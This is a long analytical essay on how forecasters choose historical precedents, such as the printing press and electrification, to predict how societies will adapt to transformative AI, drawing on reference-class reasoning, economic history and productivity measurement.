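# Choosing historical precedents when forecasting how societies will adapt to transformative AI

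## What a reference class is, and what counts as adaptation

People who forecast how societies will adjust to artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a historical precedent, an earlier technology they use as a guide. Most choose the printing press, electricity or the internet. All three are general-purpose technologies, meaning they are used across most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. The choice of precedent matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the farming or industrial revolutions did, or more.

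Forecasters can give very different answers to how long AI will take to reorganise most work, depending on which precedent they choose, before they consider anything about AI itself. One who picks the internet would answer a decade or two, because the web opened to the public in 1991 and most office work in rich countries ran through it by about 2010. One who picks electricity would answer forty years, counting from Thomas Edison's New York power station of 1882 to around 1920, when electric motors finally drove most American factory machinery. Printing gives a longer wait still, since Johannes Gutenberg finished his Bible around 1455 and scholars got their first scientific journals in 1665, some 210 years later.

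### Forecasting from past cases

The vocabulary for this kind of reasoning comes from research on why projects run late. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. *Beware the 'inside view'* gives his account of what happened. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Minutes earlier, Fox's own guess had been as optimistic as the others. The team carried on, and the book took eight years.

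Fox's other teams are a **reference class**: a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case for their outcomes to guide the forecast. The **base rate** is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred within that class. Here, 40 percent of the teams failed and the rest took seven to ten years. A forecaster who works from those outcomes takes the **outside view**. Kahneman's team had taken the **inside view**, reasoning about what would affect their own project, such as the chapters still to write and the time the first two had needed. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen class will show roughly where the answer lies.

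Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained in *Intuitive Prediction* why inside views of plans tend to be optimistic. A building opens on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but there are many of them, and people don't intuitively combine their probabilities. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65 percent.

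Their remedy keeps both kinds of evidence. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates its average and spread, and makes an intuitive guess about the new case. Then comes the harder step, judging how closely such guesses have tracked outcomes in the past, expressed as a correlation ρ. The corrected forecast is:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the correlation ρ between the editor's past guesses and actual sales is 0.6. The forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. If the editor's guesses have been uncorrelated with sales, ρ is zero and the class average is the best forecast for every book. Even a fairly informative guess adds little precision. Under standard statistical assumptions, it multiplies the width of the range of likely outcomes by √(1 − ρ²), so a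 ρ of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8 percent.

Using a reference class requires a record of past outcomes. Publishers have thousands of past books to draw on, and weather forecasters, who find out the next day how accurate they were, give temperature ranges that are about as wide as they should be. Kahneman and Tversky report that in most other fields, when people give a range they are 98 percent sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time.

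There are too few general-purpose technologies to give a stable class average. The three rough lags from the opening question, 20, 40 and 210 years, give the formula a class average of 90 years, but this falls to 30 without printing and rises to 125 without the internet. There is also no long run of past forecasts of this kind from which to estimate ρ. Kahneman and Tversky described many prediction problems as "essentially unique", citing the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia, both forecasts about technology. For such problems, they wrote, an expert has only the particulars of the case to go on.

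They did offer a partial solution. Even if the costs of developing two unlike products can't be compared, the percentages by which the projects went over budget may be comparable. A forecaster of adaptation could similarly ask how badly people at the time misjudged the pace of electricity or the internet, rather than how many years each one took. Those errors more plausibly belong to a single reference class, though the class is still tiny.

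### One case, many classes

Forecasters have few cases, but even with plenty they would face the **reference class problem**. Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no obvious way to choose which class to use.

Accurate base rates for two reference classes may not narrow down the rate for cases that belong to both. Suppose that 90 of 100 past hospital projects finished late, as did 30 of 100 past projects by a builder named Smith, who is about to build a hospital. The first base rate suggests a 90 percent chance of delay, and the second suggests 30 percent. The natural solution is to look only at hospitals that Smith has built. Say there are ten, counted in both sets of figures, but nobody recorded their results separately. If all ten finished late, so did 80 of the other 90 hospitals and 20 of Smith's other 90 projects. If all ten finished on time, the late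 projects were the other 90 hospitals and 30 of Smith's other 90 projects. Both possibilities fit the figures, so the rate of delay for Smith's hospitals could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

In practice people settle such cases by making a causal judgement that comes from outside the statistics, for instance that the builder affects delays more than the type of building does. Treating probabilities as personal degrees of belief does not help much either, because people still have to decide which frequencies should shape those beliefs.

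Narrowing the class until it fits the case perfectly also fails, because too few cases remain. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 essay by a "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), gives the example of forecasting Kim Jong Un's survival. One possible class is North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. Another is Kim's brother, father and grandfather, who died at 46, 70 and 82. Dictators of small countries would be a better class. Dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme would be better still, but that class has one member. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for books: the broadest class gives the most reliable average, but its members may be too varied for that average to be much use in predicting the book in question.

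AI falls into at least as many classes as Kim does. It is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It is also a medium for producing and passing on text, a class that includes printing and the internet but not electricity. It is labour-saving machinery and software as well. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 philosophy paper that cites Hans Reichenbach for the original problem, argues that statistical tools help when someone has to make a great many predictions at once, but accepts that they cannot solve the problem for an individual case. Society's adaptation to AI is an individual case, but formal methods can still make the choice of precedents more disciplined, mostly by giving each one a **similarity weight**, a share of influence in the forecast set by how closely it resembles the new case.

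### "Reference class tennis"

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the sharpest argument over whether the outside view works for AI. Hanson had been recommending it to futurists for years. In his 2005 mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process behind an innovation without checking how long similar innovations took. He added in the same discussion that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement.

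In 2008 he applied the method to the largest case available, the few times that growth had switched to a faster mode. The doubling time fell from 34 million years for animal brains to 230,000 years for the population of human hunters, 860 years for the population of farmers, and about 15 years for the modern industrial economy. Extrapolating from these, he estimated that the economy would double every week or two in the next mode.

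One writer had put belief in a coming AI transformation in the class of prophecies of a new world, which allegedly have a success rate of zero. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that anyone can propose a reference class. His own class for self-improving AI would have two earlier members, the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and he would conclude from it that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. He called this kind of dispute “reference class tennis”. The classes give incompatible forecasts, and whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that the event resembled their class all along.

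Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works when a new case closely resembles many past ones. A student who has planned to finish homework ten days early, and has finished one day early every time, will probably finish one day early again. Hanson's growth modes are few and unlike one another, and calling them all growth modes does not make them similar. Yudkowsky made the same complaint in an earlier dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), in which a character named Plato argues that the dead return to life because sleepers wake. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and stays out. Neither can show that his comparison is the right one. Yudkowsky thought that two people who argue about causes at least have something they can eventually test.

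In the comments on the 2010 essay, Hanson objected, fairly, that he had never treated one projection as the end of the discussion. His main argument was that inside and outside views lie on a continuum; everyone reasons with abstractions. An outside view uses ones close to the surface, whose value is widely known, while an inside view uses deeper ones and longer chains of inference. He therefore wanted people to compare abstractions openly, by their track records and by what each one leaves out. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" would have to be judged the same way.

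Another problem with applying the outside view to transformative AI is that it "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events", as Kahneman and Dan Lovallo admit in a 1993 paper quoted in Hanson's *Beware the Inside View* (2007). Kahneman and Tversky had defended this limitation in 1977, arguing that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. Accepting those misses is a good policy for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but it is less comforting when there is only one case and we don't know whether it is exceptional.

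Yudkowsky seems right that a bare appeal to "the" outside view settles nothing here, and *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) suggests saying "an outside view" for this reason. But his argument was about machines that improve themselves, and Hanson's position is easier to defend for adaptation. The technology differs each time, but those who must adapt to it are much the same: firms that must retrain staff, courts that wait for cases, and people in mid-career who would rather not start again. To that extent, the precedents do belong to one reference class. A comparison with them has to establish how far AI also changes those who adapt and how they do it.

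### Deployment, diffusion and adaptation

Much of the disagreement about pace arises because people are timing different processes. **Deployment** means making a capability available to users. A company can release a new AI model to its subscribers in an afternoon. **Diffusion** is the spread of actual use, measured by who uses the technology, how much and for what. If half of a country's accountants have tried the model but most of them only tidy up emails with it, diffusion is wide but shallow. **Adaptation** covers the changes in skills, firms, laws and norms by which a society adjusts. For example, an accounting firm might hire fewer or different juniors and stop billing by the hour, and a regulator might decide who is responsible for mistakes in an AI-drafted audit. Much of this requires **complementary investment**, the spending on buildings, training and reorganisation that a technology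 needs before it yields a return.

Fast deployment is weak evidence of fast adaptation because it removes only one source of delay. Slow gains in national productivity do not show that few people use a technology, though this inference is also common. Many people may be using it heavily inside organisations that have not yet changed.

A **lag** is the time between two events in a technology's history, such as its first sale and a measurable productivity gain. The length of a lag is meaningless unless the forecaster names both events, and each of the usual precedents has more than one possible start event and end event.

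| Precedent | Possible starts | Possible ends | Shortest lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Movable type in China, about 1040; Gutenberg's Bible, about 1455 | Luther's challenge to the Church, 1517; first scientific journals, 1665 | about 60 years | about 625 years |
| Electricity | Faraday's discovery of induction, 1831; Edison's New York station, 1882 | Motors drive most US factory machinery, about 1920; nearly all US farms have power, mid-1950s | about 40 years | about 125 years |
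| Internet | First link of the ARPANET research network, 1969; public web, 1991 | About half of US adults online, 2000; mass remote work, 2020 | 9 years | 51 years |

Even the ranking of technologies by speed depends on which start and end points we choose. The internet was slower than electricity if we time the internet from the ARPANET to mass remote work, and electricity from Edison's station to the motor-driven factory. The end points also mix diffusion with adaptation, since adults going online is diffusion and a factory rebuilt around motors is adaptation. The three lags in the opening question have the same problem. Motors in factories and journals for scholars are different kinds of event, and only the motors have much to do with most people's work.

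AI also needs a start date. A forty-year period starting with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, ended in 1996, while one starting with the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 will end in 2062. The later start is easier to defend if electricity's forty years are counted from Edison's station, because both events offered a working product to paying or potential customers. If electricity's count starts with Faraday's laboratory work instead, AI's should also start with laboratory work.

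Three features of AI could make a historical comparison misleading even when a forecaster has measured the lag properly. The first is speed. AI may improve so quickly that the old delays shrink, or so quickly that institutions adjust to a version that is already obsolete. The second is agency, the capacity to carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one, which no press or motor had. The third is the ability to replace human thinking. In economics, the **elasticity of substitution** measures how easily one input to production can replace another. If it is high for AI and human thought, firms may be able to do without some of the retraining that held earlier technologies back.

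## The printing press as a precedent

Of the three usual precedents, printing took the longest to affect society, but the press itself spread quickly. About two hundred European cities had presses within fifty years of Gutenberg's first. A forecaster who uses print as a guide to AI has to decide how much of the change over the next two centuries to attribute to the press.

### From Mainz to copyright

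Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, counts 205 cities that had adopted printing by 1500, and reports that the real price of books fell by two-thirds over the same fifty years. Guild rules did not cover the new trade, and at first neither princes nor the Church regulated it. Expensive equipment and scarce know-how slowed its spread. A full set of equipment cost what a craftsman earned in four to ten years. The mix of lead, tin and antimony that made good type was a trade secret, and the earliest known published account of how to cast type dates from 1540. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press in 1500. After that, the technology hardly changed for three centuries, and book prices fell much more slowly.

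The authorities reacted late. In 1515 Pope Leo X forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval. Two years later Martin Luther began attacking Church practices. The historian A. G. Dickens, quoted in the University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, thought Luther's thirty publications probably sold well over 300,000 copies by 1520. Rome issued a general index of forbidden books in 1559. Religious wars continued into the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, during which the output of German presses fell by about 80 percent. England licensed books before publication, with interruptions, until Parliament let the law lapse in 1695.

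Legal rights in books developed slowly too. *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar 1998), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes a landmark in 1469, when a Venetian printer obtained the right to print and sell a particular book for a set period. Such privileges went to printers, and authors in Britain had to wait for the copyright statute of 1710. The first scientific journals appeared in Paris and London in 1665, 215 years after the press, partly because a journal also needed a reliable post and a community of scientists. Nobody in 1500 was trying to start a journal, so the delay does not measure how long people took to adapt to the press.

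### The effect on cities

Economists who looked for the effects of printing in national income or productivity found none. The usual explanation is that the book trade was too small to matter. Dittmar looked for benefits outside the trade by comparing cities. Income figures for individual cities barely exist, so he used population growth instead. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so they grew only if they attracted migrants, who mostly came for work.

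Cities that had presses by 1500 had grown no faster over the previous century than cities without them. Dittmar found that they grew about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600, after controlling for their size, universities, political status, property rights and access to water.

Printers may have picked towns that were going to thrive anyway. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an **instrumental variable**, something that affects where presses went but has no other connection with growth. In the 1450s only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast type, and they and their apprentices carried the secret outwards, so nearby cities were more likely to get an early press. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth before printing, or which cities had universities. When he tried distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead, he found no significant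 effect.

The method divides one slope by another. Each time the distance from Mainz rose by a factor of about 2.7, the chance of an early press fell by 0.06, and growth over the following century fell by 0.03 on a logarithmic scale. If distance affected growth only through presses, then:

effect of a press on growth = −0.03 / −0.06 = 0.5

Dittmar's own estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.58, or 78 percentage points of extra growth. He concludes that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 percent of European city growth in the sixteenth century.

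I would put little weight on the top of that range.

 

The standard error is 0.29, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 1.15, or from almost no effect to more than a tripling. The shares of total growth also depend on printing cities not having drawn migrants away from other cities. Dittmar offers evidence for this, but it is a strong assumption because cities grew by migration.

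His result for ports matters more for adaptation because it indicates that the benefits of a press depended heavily on local commerce. Among ports, a press was associated with enough extra growth to quadruple a city's population, though the sample contains only 16 ports that had one. In other cities, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dittmar's explanation is that merchants had the most use for what printers sold. From the 1480s, presses produced hundreds of textbooks and manuals on currency conversion, interest, profit shares and bookkeeping, which were most useful to long-distance traders.

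The printing cities' lead also shrank, on simple averages, from 20 percentage points in 1600 to 7 in 1800, and in Germany the printing cities fell behind. Dittmar links the German decline to the Thirty Years War, but adds that the war can't be treated as an external shock because print had helped to spread the religious division behind it.

### The press or the people

The best-known account of how printing changed Europe is *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. As Dewar summarises it, scribes added new errors with every copy, so knowledge decayed as it spread, whereas printers could issue hundreds of matching copies. Readers in different countries could then compare the same page and send in corrections that improved the next edition. Copernicus could set ancient astronomers side by side and notice where they disagreed. Luther could do the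 same with editions of the Bible, and then reach a public too large for the Church to silence. Eisenstein accepted that this took time, and that books in the first century of print differed little from scribes' books.

Other historians doubt that the press by itself made texts uniform or reliable. Johns (2006), reviewing a book by the Cambridge librarian David McKitterick, describes standard texts as something that printers, editors and readers had to achieve together. McKitterick examined a huge number of early printed books and found that the new craft introduced variation in many ways. Readers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries worried about how many errors it was spreading. In his account, the effects credited to Gutenberg took a long time to develop fully, for reasons that were at least as cultural as technological.

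Scholars still disagree about Eisenstein's main claim. Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns's earlier work discredited her, but Stallybrass himself believes the claim is even stronger than she proposed. Eisenstein reaffirmed the claim in a later edition. A project described on the European research portal CORDIS supports a middle position, in which print's economic effects varied with how much printers competed.

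Eisenstein and Johns explain the delay differently, which matters for AI. If much of the delay was the time corrections took to build up through successive editions, as Eisenstein argues, a faster medium should shorten it. Johns argues that people had to work out whom to believe and how to hold printers responsible, and there is less reason to expect faster technology to speed that up. Dittmar's evidence on ports and the evidence on competition fit Johns's view a little better, since the same kind of press had very different effects in different places.

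### Lessons for forecasters

Dewar, writing about the internet, argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium, that networked computers were the first many-to-many medium, and that nothing in between was comparable. He expected the internet's unintended consequences to dominate, as they had with print. Erasmus's effort to produce a cleaner text of the Bible helped to split the Church, and Copernicus's effort to correct an old astronomy book helped to overturn the belief that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. Dewar therefore recommended small experiments, and expected the full effects to take decades to appear.

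That advice has held up better than his more specific forecasts. He wrote that copyright would not work on networked computers, yet film and music companies now license their catalogues to streaming services under copyright law. The old rules did come under strain, as the precedent suggested, but the precedent was a poor guide to whether they would survive.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, uses the printing press as a precedent for AI in Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024). He argues that new technology brings upheaval long before stability, and that governments should oversee its effects because they cannot control the technology itself. He cites Leo X's order of 1515 as a clumsy early attempt at oversight, though it failed to stop Luther. Wheeler also compares the press to open-source software, which anyone can copy and improve.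 The comparison fits poorly because printers kept the process for casting type semi-secret for most of a century.

In the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, the journalist Jeff Jarvis says that people distrusted early print because anybody could produce a pamphlet and its origin was unclear. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper arrived only around 1600. He thinks a technology becomes important once it is boring, because people have stopped noticing it as technology.

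The economist Tyler Cowen takes print as a reason to distrust long-range forecasts. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring. He argued that people can forecast the short term, imperfectly, but not much beyond it. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about predictions that AI will destroy humanity, since every specific scenario is unlikely. He also suspected that people who argue about such futures talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a working society. He still supported AI safety research, and he favoured going ahead with AI, partly because he thought the long period of stability was ending anyway.

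Cowen's historical claim is a little too strong. In 1474 the monk Werner Rolewinck, quoted by VoxEU, praised printing for opening a "treasure house of wisdom and knowledge" to the world. He had noticed printing's direct effect within 25 years, though he gave no hint that the Church would divide. Few people in 1450 may have tried to forecast the social effects of printing, in which case the lack of forecasts is weak evidence that nobody could have made them. Cowen is also not consistently agnostic, since he makes a long-range forecast himself when he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad.

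The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that ignorance about an outcome does not make it safe. If astronomers saw a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, not knowing what it would do would be a bad reason to relax. It would also be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might want and give extinction a 1 percent chance, because the items need not be equally likely and anyone can make the list longer. Alexander notes that base rates lead to disputes that members of the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis". A hundred or so major inventions since farming have not killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero, but by Alexander's count more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests a rate near 100 percent.

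Alexander is right about the logic, although Cowen did expect serious disruption and never quite said that all would be well. Alexander's own rule, that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50 percent, has a problem similar to that of the list of aliens. If there are three possible outcomes instead of two, the same reasoning gives each a probability of one third. For forecasts of adaptation, Cowen's argument is best read as a case for wide ranges. Someone in 1460 could sensibly have predicted cheaper books, but a prediction of how churches and governments would cope, cheerful or gloomy, deserved little confidence.

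### Copying and composing

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) treats AI models as a social technology, more like a printing press, a market or a bureaucracy than a person. These three work in very different ways, and a press, unlike a bureaucracy, makes no decisions, so anyone who compares AI to the printing press needs to say which property the two share.

*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, offers a way to do this. It describes a technology by the human activity it affects (its site), the principle by which it organises that activity (its logic) and the technical means it uses (its mechanism). A card catalogue and a search engine both help people find information by pointing to sources, but their mechanisms differ. A language model serves the same activity by a different logic,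 composing an answer from statistical patterns in its training text.

The framework then separates structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and human choices. Qadri and colleagues classify the thousands of identical texts that print produced as structural, and the split in the Catholic Church as contingent, because the split depended on translations into everyday languages and on princes who protected the reformers. A forecaster using this scheme would not expect AI to cause a similar split merely because it also spreads ideas cheaply.

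The sorting is harder than it looks because, according to McKitterick and Johns, the press did not guarantee uniform copies. Qadri and colleagues accept that people will disagree about where to draw the line, and want the framework to make those disagreements explicit.

The main weakness of the precedent is that a press only copies existing text, whereas a language model produces new text. Printing made copies cheap, but an author still had to write the book and an expert still had to judge it. People also use language models to make judgements, such as whether a contract is sound. Some of the delays in the spread of print are also a poor guide to AI. In the late 1500s, carrying books about 360 kilometres added 20 percent to their price, and many people could not read. AI reaches a largely literate public over existing networks.

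The delays that came from learning whom to trust look more relevant. Qadri and colleagues argue that language models weaken the link between a claim and its source because they blend their sources before producing an answer. In their view, adding citations afterwards does not restore the link, and having the model look up documents before it answers only partly limits the damage. Unlike a signed encyclopedia entry, a model's answer has no author for readers to challenge. Jarvis's account of anonymous pamphlets suggests that early print had a similar problem, and Europeans took generations to develop publishers and journals that readers could trust by name. Societies adapting to AI would also have to find ways of checking text that no particular person wrote.

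### A case chosen for its fame

People choose the printing press as a precedent because it is famous for changing so much, which biases the comparison. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new technologies transform society, and that people remember nine of those ten but only one of the other 90. Nine in ten of the technologies they remember will have been transformative, although only one in ten of all new technologies were. Dewar mentions airships, whose prospects people wildly overestimated, and citizens' band radio, which never became widespread. Few people would now choose either as a precedent. Fame can also make the lag between an invention and its effects seem longer, because historians keep tracing later events back to a celebrated invention, and forecasters can use any of those events to mark the end of the lag.

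One check is to look at places where the same technology had smaller effects. Dittmar does this within Europe by including cities without presses. The contrast is greater outside Europe. Dewar notes that China had movable clay type by about 1045 and Korea had metal type in the thirteenth century, but neither saw changes like Europe's. He attributes this to the thousands of Chinese characters, and to Korean scholars who kept using them after King Sejong introduced an alphabet in 1446. But China had long had plenty of printed books without a Reformation. Its printers made them from carved wooden blocks, which suited the script, so movable type offered them less.

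Dewar also writes that Islamic empires suppressed printing until the nineteenth century, and cites a suggestion that printing threatened the oral transmission of the Quran. The Ottoman record is more mixed. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and Ibrahim Müteferrika published books in Turkish there from 1729 with the sultan's permission, but printing in Arabic script remained rare for another century.

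A reference class of all societies with access to movable type would give a much wider range of outcomes than Europe alone, from a religious revolution within 70 years to long periods in which little changed. Print is therefore weak evidence for any particular lag between invention and social change, and somewhat better evidence that the outcome depends on script, trade, religion and politics.

Dewar drew a firmer conclusion, that the countries that regulated printing least gained the most, and that governments should leave the internet largely alone. But the countries he compared differed in much more than regulation, and England fits his conclusion poorly. It still licensed books in 1687, when Isaac Newton published the *Principia* with Samuel Pepys's official permission to print on the title page.

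## Electricity as a precedent

Historians can measure the economic effects of electricity more directly than those of printing, which they have to infer from the growth of cities. For electricity, they can compare the horsepower of American factory motors with factory output, decade by decade. A factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, a year after Edison's power station opened, but productivity in American manufacturing didn't surge until the 1920s. People who expect a slow adjustment to AI often cite this delay. Whether it supports them depends on what caused it and how many of those causes apply to AI.

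### Three ways to drive a factory

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change to electric power in factories from the reports of engineers who took part in it. Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned line shafts, which were metal shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

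At first, factory owners used electric motors only to replace steam engines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Switching to electricity made sense for a mill that could get cheap power from a dam upriver, or for a workshop too small to run a steam engine efficiently, but steam was still cheaper for most big plants in the early 1890s.

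The next arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. By 1892 General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, and managers could shut down any shop that was idle. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so this saved less than 1 percent of total costs.

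Unit drive put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, and it usually cost somewhat more to install. But it let managers arrange machines in the order that work passed through them. Overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been, and a growing firm could extend its building without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports of 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have switched even if electric drive had used several times as much power.

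Engineers knew about these gains by 1901, yet unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. One reason was that toolmakers were still building machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted just 30 percent of their range for unit drive. Another was the supply of power. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, and buying it became economical for most of them only after utilities had built large turbines and regional networks. Finally, few owners would scrap a plant that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962, and utilities found it easier to sell the new system to firms that were putting up new buildings.

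### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came. The productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

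By 1919, electricity already supplied more than half the power for machinery but had produced little measurable gain in productivity. Output per hour rose by 12 percent in the decade to 1919 and by 72 percent in the decade after. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years before it began to rise.

David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for, rose by about five percentage points in American manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s. David linked roughly half of that increase to the spread of secondary motors, the electric motors that drove the machinery.

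*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) offers some explanations for the other half. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. War interrupted this immigration, and Congress then restricted it. Relative to prices, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to get more output from each worker. Businesses were also investing heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive from the start. The acceleration occurred in 13 of 14 industry groups, as one would expect if the causes were general.

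A shortage of workers therefore helped end the wait, and nobody planning a factory in 1900 could have foreseen when that shortage would come. The forty-year delay is probably not a fixed interval that other technologies will repeat. The shortage also makes it hard to isolate electricity's share of the gains. The think tank ITIF (2018) cites an estimate that electricity and the internal combustion engine together accounted for 30 percent of US productivity growth between 1899 and 1941, but considers it too low because it covers only a narrow set of uses.

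Britain electrified later than the United States, but faster. Parliament created a central electricity board in 1926, most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute this speed to copying, since a follower need not repeat the pioneer's mistakes. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, against more than 5 percent in America in the 1920s. American employers could hire many high-school graduates, who learned new routines easily, and American managers had long experience of high wages. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and no new system of technical schooling had replaced them.

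### Investment that the statistics miss

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, offer a general account of why productivity can stall while a useful technology spreads. Economists calculate total factor productivity growth as a remainder:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Statisticians count the work that goes into a firm's complementary investment as an input, but they mostly don't count the results, such as new processes and trained staff, as output.

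Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year, and it takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work. Recorded output drops to 90 and recorded productivity falls by 10 percent, even if the redesign is worth as much as the ten lost units. The next year all 100 work in production and make 110 units with the new process. Recorded productivity is now 10 percent above its starting level, which overstates the improvement because the new process is an asset that nobody counted as an input. Over time, the error in recorded productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J, and it disappears once the uncounted investment and the stock of uncounted assets stabilize. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this the **productivity J-curve**.

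Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the hidden assets. Investors often value a firm at more than it would cost to replace its recorded assets, and part of the excess should reflect processes and skills that do not appear on the balance sheet. By comparing many firms' market values with their recorded assets, they infer how much hidden investment comes with each dollar of, say, computer equipment. After this correction, the level of US total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. They wrote in 2018 that AI's effect was still small but growing. The method assumes that share prices are roughly right. Monopoly profits or investor enthusiasm would also raise a firm's value above the cost of its assets, and either could be miscounted as hidden investment.

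"The Productivity J-Curve" cites electrification as a case that took a generation, but electrification fits the paper's model only in part. A J-curve requires firms to make large unrecorded investments, and many of the factory owners Devine describes were instead waiting for cheaper current, better machine tools or their old plant to wear out. Output per hour also grew slowly throughout, without the dip that a J-curve involves.

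Weak productivity figures for AI are therefore hard to interpret. National statistics can look much the same whether firms are waiting, making investments that the statistics miss, or, for a while, using a technology that will never amount to much. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster has to look inside firms. A firm that is retraining its staff and rewriting its procedures may well be in the dip of a J-curve, while one that has bought licences and changed nothing resembles a factory that installed electric motors but kept its line shafts.

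### Four stages and their speed limits

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on electrification to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They criticize talk of "AI progress" for conflating four stages, and they argue that there are limits on how fast each can proceed.

Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a surge in research papers brings a proportional increase in new ideas, because researchers concentrate on fashionable topics. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were out of favour for decades. Product development then turns a method into something people can rely on. A model that usually performs a task correctly may still make a poor product. The makers of self-driving cars, for example, had to discover rare failures slowly,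 on real roads.

Early use, which they call adoption, begins when a person or firm decides to try the product. They expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but an outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Adaptation, which they include under diffusion, takes longest because organisations, norms and laws have to change. They rely on David's account of electrification, in which owners who fitted motors to old factories gained little, and it took experiments across many industries to find better layouts and new ways to hire and train people.

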